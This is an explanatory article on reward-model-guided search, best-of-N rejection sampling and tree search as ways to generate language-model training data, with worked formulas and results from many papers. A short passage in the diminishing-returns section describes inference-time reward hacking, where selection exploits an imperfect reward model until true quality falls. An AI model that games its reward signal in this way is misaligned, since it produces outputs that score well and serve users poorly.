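# Reward-model-guided search as a way to produce better training data for language models

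## How a language model's own responses become training data

In reward-model-guided search, a language model writes responses to a prompt, a second model scores them, and a search procedure uses the scores to decide which responses, finished or unfinished, to develop further. Developers then train the language model on the best responses the search finds. This method is a variation on a simpler and much more common practice, in which the model writes several independent responses to each prompt and developers train it only on the highest-scoring one. Both methods need a model that writes responses, a way to score them, a rule for choosing among them and a way to train on the chosen ones.

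### The policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and any text written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole response. The model is therefore a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, called a *policy* and written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. A policy there is a rule for choosing actions, and for a language model each action is the next token.

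Because the draw is random, one prompt yields different responses on different occasions. A setting called the temperature controls how different they are. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give the formula. The model first computes a raw number $z_v$ for each token $v$, and sampling at temperature $\tau$ then picks $v$ with probability

$$\frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}.$$

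Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with raw numbers 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At temperature 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 87 per cent and the third's falls below 2 per cent. At temperature 2, the first token's probability is only 51 per cent. At temperatures near zero, the model writes almost the same text every time, so producing different candidates to choose between requires a higher temperature. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range.

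### Reward models and verifiers

Nobody has a formula for scoring responses to a prompt like "Write a short note to my landlord about the leaking kitchen tap," but people can say which of two notes they would rather send. Developers train a *reward model* on such comparisons so that it can score responses. They usually build it by adding a small output layer to a language model, so that the network reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

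To fit that number to people's choices they assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 depend on their scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ as follows:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives one landlord note 1.5 and another 0.3. The difference is 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2)$ is about 0.77, so the model predicts that 77 people in 100 would choose the first note. The training loss for a comparison is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is 0.26 if the person chose the first note and 1.46 if they chose the other. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the comparisons.

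Adding 10 to both scores leaves the 77 per cent unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that two reward functions imply the same preferences if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. A score of 1.5 therefore means little by itself, and we can't tell from comparisons between landlord notes whether a note that scores 1.5 is better than a recipe that scores 0.9.

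For some prompts, a program called a *verifier* can check the response without relying on learned judgements. If the prompt asks for 17 times 23, the program can compare the answer with 391. If it asks for code, a test suite can run the code. A verifier is reliable about the thing it checks, whereas a reward model extrapolates from past judgements and can be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. But a verifier checks nothing else, so a solution that reaches 391 through faulty reasoning still passes. Yang and colleagues warn that coarse signals of this sort can leave models "right for the wrong reasons". Older papers on mathematical reasoning use "verifier" for a learned network that predicts whether a solution is correct, which is a kind of reward model.

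Some scoring methods fall in between. A developer can ask a capable language model to act as judge, though these judges tend to favour longer answers and are sensitive to the order in which they see the candidates. *RubricHub* (2026) describes a more explicit method. Each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, and a response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the maximum possible. The highest-scoring response is added to the training set if its score is above a threshold. Checking whether the landlord note "mentions the kitchen tap" is close to using a verifier, but deciding whether it is "polite but firm" still takes judgement.

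### Two ways to train on the result

*Supervised fine-tuning* is the plainer way. It adjusts the policy to maximise the log-probability of each token in a chosen response, given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The good landlord note becomes more probable, and so, if the training generalises, do notes like it. The responses that lost play no part.

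*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, makes use of the losers too. Its training example is a preference pair, a better response $y_w$ and a worse response $y_l$ to one prompt. Rafailov and colleagues define the loss for a pair as

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this training. The shift $s(y)$ is the increase in a response's log-probability since then. The loss falls as the better response's shift increases relative to the worse one's. At the start both shifts are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the log-probability of the better note then rises by 2 while that of the worse note falls by 3, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the input to $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. Pairs that the policy still ranks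 the wrong way round have the largest effect on its weights.

The formula comes from an older objective: maximise the expected reward, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. KL divergence is a measure, in units called nats, of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it began. This objective has an exact solution,

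$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to add up in practice. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry looks only at differences between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss. The training step thus needs no separate reward model, although when a policy learns from its own responses a reward model has often done the earlier job of deciding which response in the pair is the better one.

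Lambert describes two weaknesses of standard DPO. It weights every pair equally, so a pair of notes scoring 1.5 and 1.4 counts as much as a pair scoring 1.5 and 0.3. And because the loss depends on the gap between the two responses' probabilities, training can lower both probabilities as long as the worse response's falls faster. The lost probability then goes to texts that are not in the data, and researchers do not yet understand the practical effects well.

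### The loop

For the landlord prompt, the policy first generates four notes at a temperature of 0.9: a curt demand, a polite description of the leak that asks for a plumber this week, three paragraphs on tenancy law, and a friendly note that never says which tap is leaking. The reward model then scores them, say at −0.4, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.9, in that order. Next, the developer selects the polite request for supervised fine-tuning, or pairs it with a lower-scoring note, perhaps the curt one, for DPO. Finally, the developer retrains the policy on this choice together with those from thousands of other prompts. The updated policy then generates new notes, and the four stages repeat.

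*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the procedure in a few lines of code. The code samples 16 responses per prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one if its score clears a threshold, fine-tunes the model for two passes over the kept responses, and repeats with the updated model. Taking the highest-scoring of N independent samples is called *best-of-N*. Sampling many responses and keeping for training those that score high enough or pass a check is called *rejection sampling*.

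The rule for selecting responses affects how many training examples each prompt contributes. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored responses to each. Keeping the best response per prompt gives one example for every prompt. Keeping the five best overall gives two examples for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best response scores only 0.6. An overall ranking, like a fixed threshold, compares scores across prompts, a comparison that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined. Lambert also proposes training a second copy of the model on randomly chosen responses and comparing it with the copy trained on high-scoring ones, to test whether selecting by score helps.

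Developers regularly use this loop. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), for example, is a model that handles images and text for agents in the physical world. Its developers sampled four reasoning traces per query from an already trained policy, filtered them by answer correctness and other criteria, and kept about a million. They then went back to the pre-training checkpoint and trained it on these traces.

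The loop yields more usable data when the policy is already good. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a weather-reporting system, 31.7 per cent of the attempts by a model with 4 billion parameters earned full credit from the verifier and used the required tool, compared with 55.0 per cent for a model with 27 billion. Training on verified responses does not always improve a model. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a model sampled eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts, and the developers kept the first response, if any, that put the known correct item at the top of a list. At 1.7 billion parameters, no version trained on these responses beat the starting model on the development data.

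A likely reason for such a failure is that the model could already write every response that passes, while prompts on which all the samples fail drop out of the training set. Drawing more samples helps only when good responses turn up by chance. Search is meant to find them deliberately by building on partial successes.

### Where the idea of search came from

The idea comes from board games. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. It combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that explores many possible continuations from a position and focuses mainly on the promising ones.

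*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced *expert iteration*, a method that uses search to produce training data. A neural network, called the apprentice, picks moves quickly, while a slower tree search, called the expert, finds better ones. The apprentice plays games to generate positions, the expert searches from each position for a strong move, and the apprentice trains to imitate the expert. The improved apprentice then guides the next round of search.

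The experiments used Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. A network trained on the moves of a search with 10,000 simulations per move won 87 of 162 games against that search, without doing any searching itself. When the network guided the search, the guided search beat the unguided one in 97 per cent of games. An unguided search with twice as many simulations, which used roughly as much computation as the guided search, beat the original in only 56 per cent.

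*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, which used the same cycle on a far larger scale. AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each move and an expected result from the current position, called the value. Training shifts the probabilities towards how often the search explored each move, and the value towards the game's actual result (−1, 0 or +1). Starting from random play and given only the rules, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none.

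Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-like Tree-Search Can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, applied AlphaZero's scheme to text in a system named TS-LLM. A partial response replaces the board position, and the next sentence or token replaces the move. A learned value function estimates the final reward from a partial response. One round of training on solutions found by search raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 41.4 to 47.9 per cent when the model answered without search. Rejection sampling with 100 samples raised it almost as high, to 47.5 per cent. On a second task, in which a small model learned to write responses with a high reward, training on search data raised the average reward from 0.39 to 1.87, compared with 1.16 for rejection sampling. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that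 ran for many rounds, reached 2.53.

A year later, Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024) introduced AlphaLLM in *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing*. They attributed AlphaGo's success to a large amount of data, including games it played against itself, to tree search, and to exact feedback, since every game ends in a win or a loss.

Language falls short on data, search and feedback, most seriously on feedback. Good annotated data are scarce, so AlphaLLM generated new prompts from old ones. Tree search can be applied to text, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so AlphaLLM searched over longer chunks of text instead of single tokens. More computing power allows more prompts and a wider search, but it doesn't provide an exact rule for judging which note to a landlord is best. AlphaLLM relied on three learned critics, including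 a process reward model, which scores the steps of an unfinished response, and trained on the path the critics rated highest.

Tian and colleagues report a rise from 57.8 to 92.0 per cent on GSM8K and from 20.7 to 51.0 per cent on MATH, a harder benchmark. These gains are for the whole system, so they do not isolate the effect of training on responses found by search. They also come from mathematics, where checking against a known answer can provide much of the exactness of scoring a game of Go. There is no comparably exact way to judge a note to a landlord.

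Both systems use models that are long out of date. In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues describe search as an effective way to generate data for fine-tuning and preference learning, but they found only a few systems that run it inside the reinforcement learning loop.

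## Picking the best of several independent samples

Search has to beat a baseline called best-of-N, which samples N responses independently and returns the one with the highest score. The policy generates each response without access to the others or their scores.

Rejection sampling uses this kind of selection to produce training data. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term for best-of-N followed by fine-tuning, where the developer accepts only the top-scoring response to each prompt. A verifier can instead decide which responses to accept. The two rules differ most on hard prompts, where best-of-N returns a response even when all N are poor, but a verifier may accept none.

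Best-of-N is itself a new probability distribution over responses. If no two responses have the same score, it returns a particular response $y$ with probability

$$\pi^{(N)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N,$$

as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show. Here $F(y)$ is the probability that a fresh response scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The response $y$ wins when all N samples score at or below it and at least one of them is $y$ itself. Suppose the best possible landlord note has a probability of 1 per cent under the policy. Best-of-16 returns it with probability $1 - 0.99^{16}$, about 15 per cent. A note that is just as probable but has a middling score comes back about four times in a million.

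### Diminishing returns

If the scores of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 samples scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 scores 1.77 above, and the best of 100 scores 2.51 above. Going from 4 samples to 16 adds 0.74 standard deviations with 12 extra responses, but going from 16 to 100 takes 84 extra responses to add the same amount.

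These figures describe the score, and the gain in true quality is smaller. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a formula in which the expected gain in quality equals the gain in score multiplied by $\rho$, the correlation between score and quality, with both measured in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, best-of-16 raises quality by about 0.88 standard deviations. To reach the 1.77 that a perfect score would give with 16 samples, the same reward model would need roughly 3,000 samples. Improving the reward model can therefore help far more than drawing extra samples. The formula assumes that the correlation holds at extreme scores, but with real reward models it often doesn't. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show how true quality can then peak and fall as the number of samples grows.

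### How far selection moves the distribution

The usual measure of that movement is the KL divergence between best-of-N and the policy. To calculate it, replace each response by its rank $u$, the share of the policy's responses that score below it. For a single sample $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples it has density $N u^{N-1}$, which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected responses. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ among them, the result is

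$$\log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For N = 16 this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats. Because $e^{1.84}$ is about 6.3, a typical selected response is about six times as probable under best-of-16 as under the policy.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers have treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most make the good output certain, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as $N$ increases. The error is small when the policy rarely produces the same response twice. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the bound exceeds the true divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, which is about 0.0005 nats for $N = 16$ and a $\delta$ of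 one in a million. The expression is therefore accurate for letters and essays but can be far off for one-word answers.

Beirami and colleagues also bound the win rate, the chance that the selected response scores higher than a fresh one from the policy. It is at most N/(N+1), because the fresh response is as likely as any of the other N to score highest.

| N | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Upper bound on KL divergence, in nats | Upper bound on win rate |
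|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 99% |

### The coverage limit

The formula for $\pi^{(N)}$ implies that best-of-N can make a response at most N times as probable as it is under the policy. If the policy writes a particular proof once in 100,000 attempts, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in 100,000, however good the reward model is.

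If a fraction $p$ of the policy's responses to a prompt are good, the chance that N samples include at least one good response is $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, that chance is 1.6 per cent with 16 samples and 9.5 per cent with 100. It takes about 700 samples to reach an even chance.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, using as many as 10,000 samples per problem. On a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02 per cent with one sample to 7.1 per cent with 10,000. None of the eight Pythia models, which the researchers suspect had seen less code in training, solved any of the same problems, even with 10,000 samples. These models are old and weak, but any policy has some prompts for which even 10,000 samples would not include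 a correct one.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a related limit for imperfect reward models. They compare the response a method returns with those of an ideal policy $\pi^*$, and measure how well the original policy covers $\pi^*$ by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right].$$

If $\pi^*$ always gives one response that the policy writes once in a thousand attempts, $C$ is 1,000. In the worst case, any selection method, however much computation it uses, falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's own responses. With $C$ at 1,000 and a typical error of 0.01, this minimum is about 0.08, eight times the error. The shortfall can be this large because an average over the policy's usual responses is a poor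 measure of the reward model's accuracy on rare ones.

### Producing a correct answer and picking it

Coverage with $k$ samples also goes by the name pass@k. Testing it with exactly $k$ samples gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number N, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate the chance that a random subset of $k$ contains at least one of them:

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

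If 2 of 10 samples for a problem are correct, pass@1 is 20 per cent and pass@5 is 78 per cent. The benchmark result is the average over all problems.

A high pass@k is useful only if something can identify the correct sample. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH and used the known answers to calculate pass@k, which rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 samples to 98.44 per cent with 10,000. They also picked one answer per problem without using the known answers, by majority vote or with a reward model. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised accuracy from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the difference between pass@k and the accuracy of the picked answer the generation-verification gap. For the method that improved most, this gap grew from about 42 to 57 percentage points.

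Emadi (2026) warns in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* that results which rely on an answer key may not carry over to a deployed system, because users' questions come without one. Developers making training data often have a key. For mathematics problems with known answers, they can train on every correct sample, and pass@k directly measures the share of problems that yield any data. Without a key, the quality of the data depends on which samples the reward model picks.

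Correct samples are not equally useful for training. In *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) sampled one answer and then eight more per problem from three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, on two multiple-choice tests of logical reasoning. They then fine-tuned each model on different selections of verified responses, each covering the same number of problems. On the test LogiQA 2.0, Llama-3.1-8B began with a single-answer accuracy of 50.3 per cent. Training on 3,190 problems that the model had answered correctly at the first attempt raised accuracy to 55.8 per cent, compared with 60.3 for a random mix of verified problems and 62.6 for problems that it had first failed and then solved within eight samples. Training on all 9,429 verified problems raised it to 65.9.

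Choosing these recovered failures beat the random mix by an average of 1.57 points across the six combinations of model and test, although only one of the six differences was statistically clear on its own. Qwen2.5-7B gained almost nothing from any selection, since extra samples recovered only about 2 per cent of its test problems. The most useful failures were those that the first few samples recovered. Failures that took more samples to recover added no net gain, and filling the training set with known answers to problems that sampling had not solved lowered accuracy. These results are evidence against the idea that rarer successes make better data, though some of the late successes in a multiple-choice test may be lucky guesses.

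### From RAFT to Llama 3

In April 2023, Dong, Xiong and colleagues proposed *RAFT*, which repeats best-of-N sampling and fine-tuning in a cycle and was intended as a simpler alternative to PPO. PPO typically had to hold four models in memory at once, whereas RAFT could load its models one at a time. RAFT was also less sensitive to the scale of the rewards because it ranked only responses to the same prompt against each other.

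ReST (Reinforced Self-Training) came out the same year and selected samples by a threshold instead of a ranking. According to *Beyond Human Data* (2023), ReST fine-tuned the model in several steps and raised the threshold at each one. That paper introduced a variant that starts every round of fine-tuning from the base model to limit how far the policy drifts.

Meta used rejection sampling on a larger scale for the models in *Llama 2* (2023). It sampled only from the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on that model's best responses. Up to the fourth version of its training on human feedback, Meta used only rejection sampling, and then it added PPO. When it drew 10 to 100 samples from the trained chat model, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 gave the highest maximum reward. These are well above the common range, presumably because more varied samples are more likely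 to include a very good one.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt and used a reward model to choose the best one. Under the normal assumption, the selected response scores about 1.5 to 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. Meta skipped this rejection sampling for tool use because it had seen no gains there. For code, it at first kept only responses that received full marks from a model acting as judge, but this made benchmark results worse because it mostly removed difficult prompts. Meta then revised some of the responses to the hardest prompts until they passed. For difficult mathematics prompts, where plain sampling was weakest, it used Monte Carlo tree search with reward models that score each step.

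### Current pipelines

Training reports from 2026 describe much the same independent sampling, often with more elaborate filters. For example, the developers of Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 sampled four reasoning traces per query. Two more examples come from work on agents that look things up on the web, and "search" in their names refers only to that.

In *OpenSearch-VL* (May 2026), Chen, Feng and colleagues trained an agent to answer questions about images using web search and image-editing tools. They drew five independent attempts at each question from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o rejected attempts whose final answers didn't match the known ones. GPT-5.4 then checked whether the remaining attempts used tools sensibly, reasoned consistently with the evidence, and avoided pointless repetition. The two filters left 36,592 attempts, with an average of 6.3 rounds of tool use. Because the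 attempts came from the stronger model, that model's coverage limits the data.

In July, *SearchArt* (2026), from a team at Huawei Cloud, described a similar process. Several Qwen models made independent attempts at each query, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whether the answers were correct. Fixed rules then removed any attempt that had fewer than 3 or more than 100 turns, had over 20 per cent of its tool calls fail, gave its answer in the wrong language, or contained repetitive reasoning. The team had already discarded any of the harder questions that a strong agent failed on every attempt. This guards against faulty questions, but it also removes valid ones that are too hard for the agent.

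In *WildReward* (February 2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues drew several independent responses to each of 20,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored them, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one to make preference pairs for DPO. With four responses per prompt, all generated before training, the model's average over six benchmarks rose only from 58.1 to 58.6. With eight responses per prompt, generated during training by the current version of the model, it reached 62.6. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to fresher data, since older samples no longer match the model's outputs as it changes. But the number of responses per prompt also doubled, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

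In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analysed how the number of samples, N, affects the value of best-of-N preference pairs for training reward models. A larger N widens the quality gap between the two responses in a pair, which makes each comparison more informative but leaves few comparisons among responses of medium quality. They recommend a large N when preference labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating responses is the main expense.

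## Searching a tree of partial responses and revisions

Best-of-N generates every response from scratch. If a landlord note has an excellent opening and a rude ending, best-of-N can only accept or reject the whole note. A tree search can keep the opening and sample several new endings for it.

### Nodes, steps and branches

In a tree of partial responses, each node is the prompt plus the text written so far. The root is the prompt alone, and each leaf is a finished response. A step is the text added between one node and the next. The tree branches where the search samples several different next steps from one node, and all the responses below that node share the same beginning. Best-of-N is a tree that branches only at the root.

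A step can be as small as one token. The decoding method *ARGS*, for example, uses a reward model to weigh the policy's k most probable next tokens every time it adds one. With k = 10 and the model OPT-2.7b, *ARGS* (2024) reports that generation took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and that the reward rose by 6.8 per cent. Single-token steps make the tree as deep as the response is long, and one more token rarely gives the reward model much new information. *Inference Time Alignment with Reward-Guided Tree Search* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) adds that scoring every token may over-optimise the response towards the reward model.

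Longer steps make the tree shallower, but there are too many possible sentences to list, so the search covers only the few it samples. Feng and colleagues limited their trees for GSM8K to 8 sentences deep and 6 continuations per node. Their token-level trees were up to 64 tokens deep and 50 wide. On Game24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, raising the limit from 6 to 50 continuations per node increased one search algorithm's accuracy from 41.6 to 74.5 per cent.

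One step of a mathematical argument may need several sentences, so in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made each node a complete logical step rather than a sentence. They first fine-tuned the policy to number and title its steps, which gives the search program a clear place to end each node.

Fixed chunks of tokens work for any kind of text, though they can end in mid-sentence. Hung and colleagues tried chunks of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 tokens in their system DARWIN. A judge model preferred DARWIN's responses to GPT-4's in 28.4, 28.3, 29.6, 31.0 and 29.4 per cent of cases, respectively. Their explanation is that scores are steadier on longer chunks, but very long chunks leave too few chances to intervene. The test used 805 prompts, so some of this pattern could be chance.

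### Why search could be cheaper

Suppose a solution has four steps, the policy gets each one right half the time, and a single wrong step makes the result wrong. A full sample is correct with probability $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$, so it takes 16 samples on average to get a correct one, or 64 steps. Now suppose a perfect judge checks each step as soon as it appears, and the policy rewrites any step that fails. Each step then takes two attempts on average, so the whole solution takes an average of 8 attempts, each one step long.

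If each of $L$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, sampling whole responses until every step in one succeeds takes an average of $L/p^L$ generated steps, while retrying each step until it succeeds takes $L/p$. With ten steps and $p = 1/2$, these averages are 10,240 and 20.

Stopping early accounts for only part of the saving. If the judge stopped each sample at its first wrong step and the policy restarted from the beginning, a correct solution would take 30 steps on average. Keeping the correct prefix reduces the average to 8.

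The argument has two premises: a judge can tell early whether a step is good, and the policy cannot repair a bad step later.

Suppose the judge is right about each step with probability $q$. Half of all steps still pass, so a finished solution still takes 8 steps, but it is correct only with probability $q^4$. If a final check can recognise a correct solution, the average number of steps needed to get one is $8/q^4$. That is about 12 steps when the judge is right 90 per cent of the time, 20 at 80 per cent, and 62 at 60 per cent. Below about 59 per cent, search takes more steps than independent sampling, and at 50 per cent, which is no better than chance, it takes 128 steps, twice as many.

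Experiments confirm that search guided by inaccurate scores can do worse than no search. Feng and colleagues ran the same search with the same 7-billion-parameter policy on Game24, changing only the source of the scores. Without search, the policy solved 12.7 per cent of the puzzles. With search, it solved 9.2 per cent when the scores came from prompting a Llama model, 21.0 per cent with scores from prompting GPT-3.5, and 64.8 per cent with scores from a value function trained for the task.

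Ordinary reward models can be unreliable on unfinished text because they are trained on complete responses. In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) scored many responses to one prompt, and found almost no correlation between the scores at a third of each response's length and the scores of the finished responses. In another example, the score of an explanation of statistical variance fell by 6.13 points at the sentence that introduces the formula, then rose by 4.12 when the explanation began to define the symbols. A search that pruned right after the drop could have discarded a good answer, so search needs scores designed for partial responses.

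The second premise holds better for some tasks than for others. A wrong sum early in a calculation usually makes everything after it wrong, but a note to a landlord that omits the tap in its first sentence can mention it in the second. Suppose, in the four-step example, that the policy later repairs half of its wrong steps without taking extra steps. Each step is then right in the end with probability 0.75, and independent sampling needs about 13 steps instead of 64. Search with a perfect judge still needs 8, so it loses most of its advantage. Models trained to reason at length often notice and correct their own mistakes, which makes it riskier to discard a prefix at its first error.

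### Beam search

Beam search is the simplest way to put this into practice. It keeps a fixed number of prefixes, called the beam. In each round, the policy writes several continuations of every prefix in the beam, the judge scores the extended prefixes, and the search keeps the best as the new beam. It stops when the responses are complete. Reward-guided beam search ranks prefixes by estimated value instead of by their probability under the language model, as traditional beam search does.

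With a beam of 4 and 4 continuations per prefix, every round after the first produces 16 candidate steps. A five-step response requires generating at most 80 steps, as many as 16 complete samples. The work within a round can run in parallel, which makes beam search fast.

Any comparison with independent sampling has to count the extra text that search generates. On GSM8K, beam search that keeps a single prefix raised the accuracy of Feng and colleagues' policy from 41.4 to 52.5 per cent, but it generated 485 tokens per problem instead of 98. When they spent 500 tokens on independent samples and took a vote weighted by a reward model, accuracy was almost the same, at 52.3 per cent. On Game24, search was clearly better, reaching 64.8 per cent with 369 tokens, while independent sampling reached 50.6 per cent with 684.

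The main weakness of beam search is that it never returns to a prefix it has dropped, even if that prefix narrowly missed the beam and all the higher-scoring ones later turn out badly.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree and can return to any part of it. Each round has four stages:

1. *Select.* Starting at the root, move to the most promising child, then to that node's most promising child, and so on until reaching a node with no children.
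2. *Expand.* Sample several possible next steps from that node and add them to the tree.
3. *Roll out.* From each new node, let the policy finish the response by ordinary sampling, once or several times. The average score of these rollouts is the new node's first estimate of value.
4. *Back up.* Update the average value and the visit count of every node on the path back to the root.

Selection has to balance nodes that have done well against nodes that the search has hardly tried. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, use a rule called PUCT, of the same kind as AlphaZero's. From a node $s$, it selects the step $a$ with the highest value of

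$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far below step $a$, and the prior $P(a \mid s)$ reflects the probability the policy assigns to that step. $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the step, $N(s)$ is the total across all steps from $s$, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of exploration. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the search visits the step more often and grows as it visits other steps from $s$.

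This example reuses the landlord prompt, with scores scaled between 0 and 1 and $c = 1$. The policy has proposed three openings: A describes the leak (prior 0.5), B cites the tenancy agreement (0.3), and C is a blunt demand (0.2). One rollout from each has scored 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively, so $N(s)$ is 3. The table gives the value, the bonus and their sum at three successive selections.

| Opening | First selection | Second selection | Third selection |
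|---|---|---|---|
| A: describes the leak | 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83 | 0.40 + 0.56 = 0.96 | 0.60 + 0.33 = 0.93 |
| B: cites the agreement | 0.60 + 0.26 = 0.86 | 0.33 + 0.17 = 0.50 | 0.33 + 0.20 = 0.53 |
| C: blunt demand | 0.20 + 0.17 = 0.37 | 0.20 + 0.22 = 0.42 | 0.20 + 0.26 = 0.46 |

The search first selects B and samples two continuations of it. Their rollouts turn into legal threats and score 0.3 and 0.1. Backing up these scores lowers B's average to (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1)/3, or 0.33, over three visits. A now has the highest total, so the search expands A, and two new rollouts score 0.9 and 0.5. A's average rises to 0.6. The third selection picks A again, then the continuation that scored 0.9. A beam search that kept only the opening with the highest-scoring first rollout would have kept B and never found this note.

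Rollouts avoid the problem of scoring unfinished text because the reward model or verifier receives only complete responses, but they take a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues sampled 4 next steps per expansion and 4 rollouts from each, for a total of 16 completions. Four expansions therefore require as many completions as their independent-sampling baseline, which used 64 responses per prompt, although completions from deep in the tree are shorter. Scoring the rollouts took little computation because the prompts set conditions that code can check, such as exactly seven parentheses. Most of a rollout's score was the share of conditions it met, and a fifth came from the policy's own evaluation.

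A trained value function can replace the rollouts, as in AlphaZero. Feng and colleagues tested two searches of this kind. One runs several simulations before choosing each step and never revises the choice. The other restarts from the root each time, so it can use more computation to reconsider its early steps. On chess endgames, both did much better than a simple search that keeps one prefix. The first won 96.9 per cent of games, compared with 67.8 per cent for the simple search. On GSM8K, where solutions are short, neither did better than the simple search. Backing up values seems to help mainly when the consequences of a step appear much later.

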